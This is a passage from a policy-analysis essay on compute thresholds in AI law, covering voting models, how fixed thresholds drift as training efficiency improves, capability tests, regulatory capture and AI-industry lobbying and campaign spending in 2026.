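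The median minimises the total distance from people's preferred thresholds, while the average, here 10^26.2, minimises the total squared distance. Majority rule, which selects the median, therefore gives the best result if everyone's losses grow in proportion to distance and at the same rate. It also gives the best result if losses grow with the square of distance and the median equals the average, as it does when preferences are spread symmetrically. There is little reason to expect either case in AI policy. Compliance costs probably rise roughly in line with the number of models covered, but the harm from missing a dangerous model could be far larger for some people than for others.

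New evidence can also change which threshold is best without affecting any votes. Suppose that covering a model between 10^25.5 and 10^26 turned out to avoid $18 million of harm instead of $6 million. The best threshold would fall to 10^25.5, but under simple majority rule the law would change only if the evidence persuaded Clark or Davis. Persuading Evans to accept a threshold of 10^27 would not change the law, however large a concession it was for him. If the legal threshold were 10^26 and changing it required four votes, the evidence would have to persuade both Clark and Davis.

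### Paying the losers

Suppose the law sets the threshold at 10^26.5, and the people who would gain from a better one offer to pay those who would lose. Moving to 10^26 would bring Adams's and Brown's constituents a combined $320 million a year and cost the constituents of Clark, Davis and Evans $40 million each. The net gain is $200 million, as before. Under simple majority rule, Adams and Brown need one more vote. They could offer Clark's constituents a tax credit worth $50 million a year, and the constituents of all three would be better off.

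The political Coase theorem is the claim that politicians will always reach such bargains if bargaining takes no time, effort or money. It is named after the economist Ronald Coase, who made a similar argument about private disputes. Daron Acemoglu's 2003 paper *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* explains why it often fails. A court can enforce a deal between two companies, but no authority above the state can make its future rulers keep their predecessors' promises.

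Either side could break the bargain over the threshold. If Clark's constituents received all the money at once, she could join Davis and Evans in the next session and return the threshold to 10^26.5. Yearly payments would give her a reason to keep the bargain, but she would have to trust the others. If an election replaced Davis with someone as strict as Brown, the strict members would have a majority without Clark and could keep the threshold while canceling her constituents' tax credit. Clark can foresee this, so she may refuse the deal.

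*Efficient Policy Choice in a Representative Democracy* (Besley and Coate, 1995) analyses this problem over two elections. A government can make an investment, such as building roads or schools, that would raise people's earnings later. Everyone could benefit if the winners compensated the losers through taxes once the gains arrived. But whoever holds power by then will set the taxes, and may not compensate the losers. A leader who would need the compensation herself may therefore turn down an investment that could have benefited everyone. A threshold resembles such an investment because developers pay for compliance now, while the accidents it prevents would have happened later.

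Besley and Coate give two other reasons why a government might reject a good investment. The investment may change what later leaders want to do, or who becomes a leader. A threshold could have similar effects if, for example, it changed which companies could afford to lobby.

Besley and Coate also prove that democratic choices are efficient in a weaker sense. Given how later elections will turn out, no other choice available today would make everyone better off. A threshold of 10^26.5 can be efficient in this sense and still waste $200 million a year, because moving to 10^26 without compensation would hurt Evans's constituents. Besley and Coate still regard the loss of an investment that could have benefited everyone as a "political failure", comparable to the market failures that economists use to justify regulation.

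Laboratory evidence supports the emphasis on commitment. *The Political Coase Theorem* reports an experiment on bargaining between people with unequal power. Groups reached better outcomes when they had more ways to bind themselves to their promises, even when doing so meant redistributing power.

Requiring four votes can provide some of this commitment. Adams and Brown would have to pay both Clark's and Davis's constituents. At $50 million each, that would still leave their own constituents $220 million better off. Afterwards, Clark and Davis could block any attempt to cancel the credit, and Adams and Brown could block any attempt to raise the threshold. This works only if the credit is permanent. If the legislature had to renew it every year with four votes, Adams and Brown could end it by voting no.

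### When the threshold is part of a larger bill

A real bill also specifies what developers above the threshold must do and, if it is federal, whether it overrides state laws. Suppose the five legislators must choose among three packages.

| Package | Threshold | Duty | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict national law | 10^26 | Audits | Displaced |
| Light national law | 10^26.5 | Disclosure | Displaced |
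| Light federal floor | 10^26.5 | Disclosure | Stronger ones remain |

Adams and Brown rank the strict national law first, the light floor second because it lets states go further, and the light national law last. Clark and Davis dislike audits and would rather leave the states alone, so they rank the light floor first, the light national law second and the strict one last. Evans mainly wants to spare developers from following many different state laws, so he ranks the light national law first, the strict one second and the light floor last.

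Whichever package becomes law under simple majority rule, a majority would replace it with one of the others. The strict national law beats the light floor by three votes to two, with Evans joining Adams and Brown. The light floor beats the light national law by four to one. The light national law beats the strict one by three to two, with Evans joining Clark and Davis.

In *A Bargaining Model of Legislative Policy-making*, Banks and Duggan call the median voter theorem's predictions compelling when policy varies along one dimension, but describe the results for several dimensions as "quite negative". Richard McKelvey proved the best-known of these results in 1976. Unless preferences balance one another with unusual symmetry, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other, even one that almost everyone dislikes, so whoever controls the order of votes could get almost any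 policy.

McKelvey assumed that members vote for whichever option they prefer at each step, without thinking ahead. Suppose Adams is chair and wants the strict national law. She could hold a first vote between the two light packages and then put the winner against the strict law. If members vote as McKelvey assumed, the light floor wins the first vote and the strict law wins the second. But Clark and Davis might anticipate this and vote for the light national law in the first round, because it can beat the strict law and the floor can't. Adams would then get the package she likes least.

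She could avoid this by starting with a vote between the two national laws and putting the winner against the floor. Evans would have to support the strict law in the first round, because the light national law would then lose to the floor, which is his last choice. A chair can therefore still have power over members who think ahead, though her job is harder. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* reaches a similar conclusion about legislatures in general. Earlier researchers had found that a chair has much less influence over members who think ahead, but they had considered only one type of voting procedure. Under the wider range of procedures that legislatures such as Congress actually use, the chair's influence is greater, even over members who think ahead.

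Cycles can also appear when a bill changes only one number, if having no law differs from the bill in some other way. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a town voting on how much to spend replacing a bridge. The possible budgets lie on a line, but the old bridge does not, because keeping it is a different kind of choice. If the old bridge is good enough, the voters who want the cheapest and the most expensive replacements may both prefer keeping it to building the middle voter's choice. Having no federal AI law could be like keeping the old bridge if any federal law would displace state ones. Members who value strict state laws and members who oppose any new duties might then combine to defeat the median member's federal threshold. Placing "no rule" at 10^27.5 would then misrepresent how they vote.

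Requiring four votes removes the cycle among the three packages. The light floor would still beat the light national law, but no other challenge would get four votes, so the light floor and the strict national law would each survive once enacted. A legislature could also avoid the cycle by voting on the threshold separately from everything else. Under simple majority rule, the threshold would then return to 10^26.5, and the legislature could no longer offer Clark something on another issue in return for accepting 10^26.

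## How quickly does a fixed threshold stop fitting the technology?

So far, the harm figures in the illustrative example have stayed the same while the official and the legislators decided what to do about them. A threshold written into a statute stays at 10^26 operations even as real models change. Developers learn to get more out of each operation, so a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2028 will probably be more capable than one trained with the same number in 2025. Falling prices will also let more companies train models with that many operations.

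### Compute as a proxy for risk

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend using compute with a chain of correlations. More training compute usually lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts data, and a lower loss usually brings greater capabilities. More capable models can do more damage, because people can misuse them for more dangerous purposes and will rely on them more heavily. The correlations are imperfect, so they call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

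They defend it anyway because it is easy to calculate and hard to game. A developer who cuts compute without improving its methods gets a weaker model, but may be able to lower a model's score on a particular test without making it less dangerous. Using more compute also costs more money. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a final training run at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, assuming a chip price they admit is optimistic. A high compute threshold therefore exempts most startups and universities.

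Under this proposal, the threshold would be only a first filter. A developer whose model exceeded it would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would help determine which safeguards the law required. If the filter picked out a harmless model, the developer would bear the cost of the tests and perhaps of some temporary precautions.

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that compute alone is too unreliable even to sort models into tiers. She says its relationship with risk is uncertain and changing quickly, because better data and training methods let small models overtake large ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, easily outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5 per cent as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). She also points out that neither the EU nor the Biden administration justified its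 choice of threshold, and that larger models produce more toxic text and leak more private data even at scales far below either threshold.

The comparisons between small and large models are weaker evidence than they look. Parameter count doesn't determine training compute, since a small model trained on a lot of data can use as much compute as a larger one trained on less. Many of the small models are also newer, so the comparisons show that methods improve over time, but they don't show that compute has stopped mattering among models of the same date. Any comparison based on toxic text also has limited relevance, because toxic text is not the main concern of frontier laws.

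Heim and Koessler accept that methods improve but expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. If they are right, a compute threshold can work as long as someone keeps it up to date, but if Hooker is right about the speed of change, it may be wrong before anyone can correct it.

### What a count of training operations misses

Better training methods are the most predictable source of error in a fixed compute threshold. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 (95 per cent range: five to fourteen months). At that range of rates, a result that takes 10^26 operations today might take 10^25.5 in eight months to two years. The paper measures performance by how well models predict text, which may not improve at the same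 rate as their ability to help with a cyberattack.

Developers also improve models after the main training run, for instance by fine-tuning them on examples of good answers. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can help as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, although fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 per cent to the compute used. They would leave this extra compute out of the total, because measuring it for every fine-tuned version would be burdensome and change little. The EU and California include it. The choice matters more if a developer uses a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

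Hooker warns that rules that leave such details open create loopholes. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU's rules and Biden's order both relied on developers to report their own compute, with no independent technical way to verify the figures.

Distillation lets a developer avoid much of the training by training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. Maldonado explains that the smaller model inherits much of the larger one's behaviour at a fraction of the cost. The EU's compute count includes operations used to generate artificial training data, but presumably not the larger model's original training. New York's law explicitly covered distilled models until amendments in March 2026 replaced its definition with California's. Maldonado gives no measurements, so it remains unclear how much of a model's most dangerous knowledge survives distillation.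 If the larger model was above the threshold, its developer should at least have assessed the risk already.

A count of training operations also excludes the compute a model uses when it answers, which researchers call inference compute. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before replying, and a user can run a model on the same problem many times and keep the best result. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU Act, Biden's order and the UK's voluntary approach, and finds that none imposes a duty tied to inference.

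*Beyond Training* suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 if the model spent enough compute on each answer, but it cites no measurement. Heim and Koessler thought such a large gain unlikely. They expected improvements after training to be incremental and noted that some work better on larger models. But they wrote before reasoning models were common, so their view and Ansari's example both need new evidence.

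Inference compute also makes it harder for outsiders to estimate how much compute was used to train a model. Epoch AI often estimates undisclosed training compute from a model's test scores. It doesn't do this for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because they use extra compute when answering, which may change how their scores relate to their training compute.

A fixed threshold based on inference compute would also become outdated. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. This suggests a given amount of computing capacity supported about 1.8 times as much agent work by the end of the year.

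### How many models are above the line

Epoch AI maintains a list of models trained with at least 10^25 operations. A version whose newest entries date from mid-2025 contains 33 models, plus 22 that Epoch could not rule out. Two of the 33 are above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 (about 4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (about 1.5 × 10^26), though Epoch calls the Claude estimate speculative.

Epoch considers its estimates precise for only nine of the 33 models. It gives no figure for eight others, which it includes because of how well they perform and how much hardware their developers have. When Epoch estimated compute from test scores for models whose true figures it knew, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model that outsiders estimate at 10^26 could easily be on either side of the legal threshold.

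These problems may explain why CSIS found only about eighteen models above 10^25 in Epoch's data in May 2026, almost a year later. A model's training compute doesn't decrease over time, so the two counts must use different standards for including a model.

The projections Maldonado cites come from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which also gives low and high scenarios for the number of notable models above 10^26.

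| Scenario | By 2027 | By 2030 | Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 | $30 billion |
| Median | About 30 | 235 | $200 billion |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 | $1 trillion |

A law could cover more models than Epoch counts, because Epoch includes only models that are historically important, widely cited or otherwise notable, and counts all variants built on one large training run as a single model.

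In the median scenario, the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. A threshold set at the level of the largest run would be only a tenth of the new largest run about eighteen months later. The number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest run grows slowly, to about 11 a year in 2030. Most of the 235 models above 10^26 would be well behind the frontier by then.

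### Lower for efficiency, higher for numbers

Efficiency gains are a reason to lower a compute threshold, because they make a model of any given size more capable, but growth in the number of covered models is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler note that efficiency gains can create both pressures, since they also let smaller companies and universities train capable models.

Cheaper chips let more developers reach 10^26 operations, but they don't change what a developer can do with that much compute. Heim and Koessler therefore suspect that the EU AI Act reflects a misunderstanding when it lists hardware efficiency among the reasons to amend its threshold. A regulator might still raise the threshold as chips get cheaper, to spare new entrants, but that would mean accepting more risk.

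An increase in the number of models above a threshold doesn't by itself justify raising it, because each model is still worth covering if doing so prevents more harm than it costs. The number does matter if the regulator can't review 200 reports properly, or if the newly covered developers are small companies for which compliance costs more.

An equally capable model may also do less damage a few years later, because society could learn to defend itself against what the model can do. Heim and Koessler therefore treat the rate of efficiency gains as an upper limit on how fast the threshold might need to fall. They add that regulators who set a threshold out of caution may be able to raise it once they understand the models better.

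Whether a threshold should fall or rise depends largely on the law's purpose. If the law is meant to catch any model that could help make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall by a factor of about three a year as efficiency improves. If the law is meant to monitor the most advanced models because nobody knows yet what they can do, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs, or about 4.6-fold a year on Epoch's median projection. Two thresholds that started at the same number and followed these paths would differ by a factor of about 14 after one year and 190 after two.

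California's law targets harms above a fixed size and also seeks to track the most advanced systems, but a single number can't serve both aims for long.

Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. Hooker recommends tying the threshold to a percentile of the models released each year, and using several measures of performance as well as compute. A percentile would keep the law focused on the leading models, but a dangerous model could fall below it simply because better ones had appeared.

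### Capability tests age too

A capability threshold also becomes outdated, even though its tests measure what a model can do regardless of how the developer built it. Each test covers a limited range of ability, and models improve beyond that range.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can be, in a skilled person's working time, before a model's success rate falls to 50 per cent. It calls this length the model's time horizon. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. A correction in March cut the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

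Suppose a law had set its threshold at a time horizon of five hours. Claude Opus 4.5 was above that in January, but a 20 per cent correction to its measured time horizon would have lowered the figure to 256 minutes, below the threshold, without any change in the model. With a 24-hour threshold, no one could have said with confidence whether Claude Mythos Preview was covered. A five-hour threshold would still have identified Mythos correctly, but as models improved, that threshold would soon have covered every new frontier model, much as an old compute threshold does.

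Failing a test is also weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Heim and Koessler note that slight changes in a question's wording can greatly change a model's answers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that even an accurate audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers adjust their models and the software around them, and people start using them differently. A model could therefore cross a capability threshold without another large training run.

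Brundage and colleagues avoid a fixed number by defining frontier systems as those whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Relative definitions like theirs and the EU's still need tests that can tell the leading models apart. Such definitions can also lift the duties that apply to a model even though it is no safer than before. A model that could help someone make a weapon last year can probably still do so after its competitors have overtaken it.

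### How a legislature responds to drift

A legislature can amend a threshold that no longer fits, but the rules that protect a law from its opponents also make it hard to update. In Steven Callander and Keith Krehbiel's model, in *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (2014), the need for more than a simple majority can stop legislators from responding when changing circumstances alter a law's effects. They see delegation to an agency as a remedy. Their model isn't about AI, so applying it to compute thresholds is an inference.

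In the illustrative example, suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and changing it takes four votes out of five. If training efficiency triples each year, it improves by half a power of ten in about a year. Models in each band then become as dangerous as models in the next band up used to be. Compliance still costs $10 million per model, and the number of models in each band stays the same.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Models a year | Harm avoided per model, before | Harm avoided per model, after | Net gain for the band, after |
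|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 to 10^25.5 | 60 | $2m | $6m | −$240m |
| 10^25.5 to 10^26 | 40 | $6m | $20m | $400m |
| 10^26 to 10^26.5 | 20 | $20m | $80m | $1,400m |
| Above 10^26.5 | 10 | $80m | At least $80m | At least $700m |

The best threshold is now 10^25.5. The existing law is worth at least $2.1 billion a year, up from $900 million, because the models it covers have become more dangerous. But it misses the 40 models just below its threshold, and covering them would add $400 million a year.

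Suppose the first four members understand what has happened and lower their favourite thresholds by the same half a power of ten. Adams then wants 10^24.5, Brown wants 10^25, Clark and Davis want 10^26, and Evans still wants no rule. The blocking interval, which used to run from 10^25.5 to 10^26.5, now runs from 10^25 to 10^26, so the existing law is still just inside it.

Adams and Brown can't lower the threshold without Clark and Davis, who now think it is exactly right. A year earlier, Clark and Davis wanted a more lenient law but were one vote short of getting it. Drift has since made the law as lenient as they wanted, so they have no reason to help change it.

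Simple majority rule would do no better at this point. It would have lowered the threshold from 10^26.5 to 10^26, Clark's new preference, and forgone the same $400 million. But the threshold could then keep falling as Clark's views changed, whereas under the four-vote rule it would fall only once Davis wanted a lower threshold too.

That happens as soon as efficiency improves any further. After another half a power of ten of improvement, Clark and Davis want 10^25.5, and four members agree that 10^26 is too high. The best threshold is then 10^25, and keeping the old law forgoes $3.4 billion a year. Most of that comes from the 40 models just below 10^26, because covering each one would now prevent $80 million of harm.

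How far the threshold falls depends on who makes the proposal. If Clark chairs the committee, she proposes 10^25.5, which still gives up $600 million a year. Adams could propose 10^25 and get it, because Clark and Davis would dislike it no more than they dislike 10^26. She can get this much because she waited. If she had made a proposal when Clark and Davis first wanted a slightly lower threshold, say 10^25.9, they would have accepted nothing below 10^25.8.

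In *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay* (2017), Callander and Gregory Martin assume that a law becomes less effective as it ages, which hurts everyone, including legislators who like its aims. Decay can break a deadlock, because a legislator may accept a new law whose aims they like less if it works better. Decay also strengthens whoever controls the proposals, as a bad existing law does in Romer and Rosenthal's model.

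Efficiency gains didn't hurt everyone in the example, because Clark and Davis were happier with the law after the first year. A compute threshold decays in Callander and Martin's sense if the number of operations stops being a useful guide to risk. Suppose the law covered 200 ordinary models but missed several dangerous distilled ones. Adams's constituents would lose protection, and Evans's would pay for compliance that protected no one. Even Evans might then vote for a more accurate measure if it didn't cover many more companies.

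Agreement is harder if the members respond to different changes. Adams and Brown might notice that smaller models have become more dangerous and lower their favourites to 10^24.5 and 10^25. Clark and Davis might notice that the law covers many more companies than they intended and raise theirs to 10^27. The blocking interval would then run from 10^25 to 10^27, twice as wide as before. The threshold would stay at 10^26, even though all four members who voted for it would like it less than when they passed it.

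## Who gains the power to weaken or defend a threshold after it becomes law?

In the example, the five legislators changed their minds only because the technology changed. Companies, campaigners and voters also try to change legislators' minds, and a threshold can give some of these groups new reasons to care about the law.

### Learning while the industry grows

Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes regulating a new industry as a race between what policymakers learn and the political power the industry gains. Policymakers don't know at first which rules would be best, and they learn mainly by seeing what happens when people use the technology, as Gans assumes. They can't learn much unless the industry grows, but growth also gives it political power. By the time policymakers know what to do, the industry may be able to stop them, and society may be unable to give up a technology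 it could have given up earlier.

Callander follows the economist Mancur Olson in arguing that organised groups matter more than opinion polls. Politicians can ignore voters who won't change their vote over an issue, but not a group that can deliver votes. An industry's ability to do that depends on how many voters work for it or its suppliers, how much the public sympathises with it, how much money it has, and whether its voters live where the electoral system makes their votes count. These factors don't grow in proportion to sales. Callander points to the cryptocurrency industry, which used the enormous market value of its largest firms to become the biggest political contributor in the 2024 US elections.

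If lawmakers' knowledge of harms and the industry's political power both depend only on the industry's size, slowing its growth doesn't help. Suppose lawmakers would be convinced of a harm once the industry earned $200 billion a year, but the industry could block a law once it earned $150 billion. Slower growth would delay both dates, but the industry could still block the law before lawmakers were convinced. Lawmakers would have to learn about the harm while the industry was smaller, perhaps by requiring incident reports, or limit the power it gained as it grew. Slower growth would help if lawmakers also learned as time passed, whatever the industry's size, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume.

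The number of votes developers need depends on the existing law. If a change takes four votes out of five, they can block a first law by winning over one member besides Evans. Once 10^26 is law, they need four votes to raise it. Passing a threshold early therefore gives it some protection, but drift gives developers another chance to block a change with a single vote. After training methods had improved tenfold, four members wanted a threshold below 10^26. If developers persuaded Davis alone to keep the old one, society would lose the $2.8 billion a year that Clark's proposal of 10^25.5 would have brought. Developers would save $400 million a year in compliance costs, so they could spend heavily on persuading Davis and still save money.

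Callander suggests two ways to win the race. One is to give an independent agency authority over AI while the industry is still weak. A legislature can overrule an agency, but obstacles such as the filibuster make that difficult. The industry might capture the agency and make it serve the companies it regulates. Callander thinks this is less likely with a new agency devoted to AI, and asks how different finance might look if Congress had created its consumer protection bureau before the abuses of the 2000s. A more modest version assigns AI to one existing agency, so that companies can't choose the most lenient regulator. In either case, the filibuster would also protect a captured agency, and lawmakers would have to choose the agency's powers before they knew what it should do.

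His other suggestion is to shape the industry so that no company has every source of political power. The companies with the most money could be separate from those with many workers and a popular message. Callander hopes that divided companies would lobby against one another and reveal what they know about the technology's dangers. But his crypto example suggests that money alone can bring a lot of political influence, and separate companies can still fund a joint campaign. He also cites his research with Li, which finds that more competition makes it harder for a policymaker to get developers to reveal what they know about harms. Rivalry in lobbying would have to outweigh that effect for the division to bring out more information.

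Early developers can also lobby against competitors by seeking standards that suit their own technical approach. Newcomers may copy that approach to be safe, leaving the alternatives unexplored. A compute threshold could become such a standard. A developer whose models used most of their compute when answering questions might defend a rule that counted only training operations, because the rule would fall more heavily on rivals with larger training runs.

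### How a rule acquires defenders

A law can also create its own supporters. Coate and Morris argue in *Policy Persistence* that people who benefit from a policy take actions that make it worth more to them, so they will pay more to keep it than they would have paid to get it. The policy can then last after the original reasons for it have gone. They show that the result can be a political failure like the one Besley and Coate describe.

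Developers who have paid to comply don't quite fit this theory, because a threshold costs them money. If a developer spends $8 million setting up a compliance system and then $2 million a year running it, repeal would save only the $2 million a year. The developer therefore has less reason to fight for repeal than it had to fight the original bill, but it still has some. It becomes a defender only if the rule also benefits it, for example by increasing customers' trust or burdening rivals that haven't yet made the same investment. The auditors whom Illinois developers must hire from 2028 will have a simpler reason to defend that law, because they would lose business if it were repealed.

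Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* examines what happened to major US reforms, including airline deregulation and emissions trading, after they passed. He finds that reforms last when they break up the old set of interests around a policy and create new ones. Kelman's *How to sustain reforms* (2008) explains that Patashnik chose reforms that served the general public but had no powerful groups behind them, which are the hardest kind to achieve. Frontier AI laws seem to belong in that category. A law that only requires developers to publish documents leaves the same companies and campaigners facing each other, so on Patashnik's account it would be fragile. A law would be more likely to last if it led companies to build their contracts, insurance and audits around it.

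Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, shows how strong such support can be. Patashnik and Zelizer write that President Lyndon Johnson was confident older people would mobilise to protect their new benefits, and that the programme became a tremendous political success. People who benefit from an AI threshold can't mobilise in the same way because they don't know that they are its beneficiaries.

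### Developers above and below the line

Different developers want different thresholds. Suppose three developers each train one model a year. Large uses 10^27 operations, Middle uses 10^26.2 and Small uses 10^25.7. Complying with the law costs a developer $10 million, and each developer gains $3 million for every rival the law covers, because the rival has to raise its prices or release its model later. These figures are also illustrative.

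| Threshold | Developers covered | Large | Middle | Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | None | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 10^26.5 | Large | −$10m | +$3m | +$3m |
| 10^26 | Large and Middle | −$7m | −$7m | +$6m |
| 10^25.5 | All three | −$4m | −$4m | −$4m |

Large would prefer no law, but if there has to be one, it wants the lowest threshold. Middle wants 10^26.5. If the legislature chooses 10^26 instead and won't raise it, Middle does better by joining Large and asking for 10^25.5, so that Small has to comply too. Small supports 10^26 most strongly, because its rivals have to comply and it doesn't. It will lose that advantage if it trains a model above the threshold, so even an unchanged threshold can lose its strongest industry supporter.

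None of this depends on whether the law makes anyone safer. If Large gained $6 million for each rival covered, a threshold of 10^25.5 would earn it $2 million a year, and it would lobby for the law even if the law did nothing for safety. This is the danger critics of AI regulation mean when they warn of regulatory capture.

### Capture, and the small-firm exemption

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours markets over public regulation, applies the economist Bruce Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists to AI regulation. Both groups wanted the law to restrict alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because they sold alcohol illegally. R Street compares AI safety advocates to sincere Baptists and large developers to potential bootleggers, who could use the advocates' arguments to justify rules that burden smaller rivals.

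R Street thinks developers have a strong motive to seek laws that hurt their rivals because they face so much competition. It cites research finding that five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, with another ten close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023. Large companies are also already organised politically, while companies that don't yet exist have no lobbyists. Lawmakers depend on developers' expertise, which gives developers a chance to define legal categories in their own favour. However, R Street gives no example of a developer obtaining such an AI law. It recommends private governance instead, through bodies such as insurers and standards organisations.

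One reply is that a law can exempt small companies. If Small didn't have to comply at any threshold, Large could gain only from the burden on Middle. Even a $6 million gain wouldn't cover Large's $10 million cost of complying. The exemption would protect Small and remove Large's reason to lobby for the law. SB 53's revenue threshold exempts smaller companies from the longer list of duties.

The protection may not last. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a threshold based on a model's characteristics will eventually cover smaller firms that can't afford to comply. He would rather regulate the companies at the frontier than individual models. A revenue threshold fits that approach better, but a successful newcomer will cross it at about the time the newcomer becomes a serious competitor, when a large developer would most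 like the law to cover it.

Ball also worries about capture by people outside the AI industry. His earlier Hyperdimensional essay, *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, discusses SB 1047, the vetoed California bill that would have created an agency to watch for catastrophic risks. Ball imagines that no catastrophe comes, but that parents start using AI to teach their children at home. Teachers' unions ask legislators for help, legislators pressure the agency, and the agency, with little else to do and a budget to protect, finds fault with the developers' safety paperwork. The version of the bill he discusses let the agency lower the compute threshold for fine-tuned models at will, so it might have been able to regulate almost any educational model.

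The story is hypothetical, and the power to lower a threshold without limit comes from one bill. Ball expects interest groups to distort a law gradually after it passes. A reader replied that having no agency could be worse, because legislators would wait until the first big scandal and then write a broader law in a panic.

### What the companies and their opponents spent

AI developers are lobbying much more in Washington. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports from company filings that in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.11 million, OpenAI $1.53 million and the chipmaker Nvidia $2.15 million. Nvidia uses a different accounting method, so its figure isn't exactly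 comparable. These sums are still modest for the technology industry, where Meta spent $5.1 million in a single quarter of 2023.

Many of the subjects listed in the lobbying filings have little to do with thresholds. Anthropic's included chip exports, children's safety online and who pays for data centres' electricity. OpenAI's included safety oversight, but also antitrust protection for competitors that share information. A filing doesn't show whether a company supported or opposed a particular provision, or whether it got what it wanted, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out.

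The main fight has been over who may regulate AI, which matters more to a developer than whether California's threshold is 10^26 or 10^26.5. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, wants one national standard to replace state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and that Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after the association asked him to veto it.

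Campaign spending is much larger than the developers' lobbying. Most of it goes through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest network in favour of light regulation, also wants a federal framework to override stricter state laws. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that it took in $50.3 million between August and December 2025. Half came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and almost all the rest came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The network had spent at least $54 million by the end of the 2026 campaign, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

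Its main opponent, Public First, spent more than $63 million by its own count. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Public First's donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to a related non-profit on the condition that none of the money went toward elections.

This is roughly the division that Callander hoped for, and it happened without the government breaking up any company. It also complicates the capture critique, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products and face similar rules, yet Brockman and Amodei funded opposite sides. Amodei may want stricter rules because he fears the technology, because they would burden competitors, or both, and his donation doesn't show which. A better test would be whether a developer that supports a law also supports exempting its smaller rivals from it.

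### What the money bought

Public First and Leading the Future fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June 2026. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First about $15 million for him. He lost despite the larger sum spent for him, but he might have lost by more without it, and voters had other reasons to choose between the candidates.

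The overall records are also hard to interpret, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. NDTV Profit reports that 41 of the group's 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Sledge calculates that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races.

Counting seats can also hide expensive failures. The journalist Molly White tracks spending by AI and crypto groups together. Her *Election results* reports that the groups achieved their aim in 80 of 88 primaries, but only 72 per cent of the money was spent on the winning side.

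Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, than on any other candidate in the general election. Two linked committees put $4.8 million into her race (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). She lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier. AI money wasn't enough to save her seat, but her defeat doesn't show that the money hurt her, because Democrats did well across the country that night.

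Helping a candidate win doesn't guarantee the candidate's support on policy either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became Florida's governor-elect and then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat whom the group also helped, now calls for federal guardrails. After the Bores race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly to the spending that Brockman, the company's president, withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million. Callander counts workers among an industry's sources of power, but these workers used their influence against the head of their own company.

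The spending might still have influenced legislators by frightening them. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, who says that Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" legislators into leaving AI safety alone. If a member drops a bill because she fears an attack that never comes, no election filing will record it. To measure that effect, researchers would need to compare what similar legislators did with and without the threat. Spending totals and win counts show how much the two sides cared about the election, but they show very little about how anyone will vote on a threshold.

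### Voters and the new Congress

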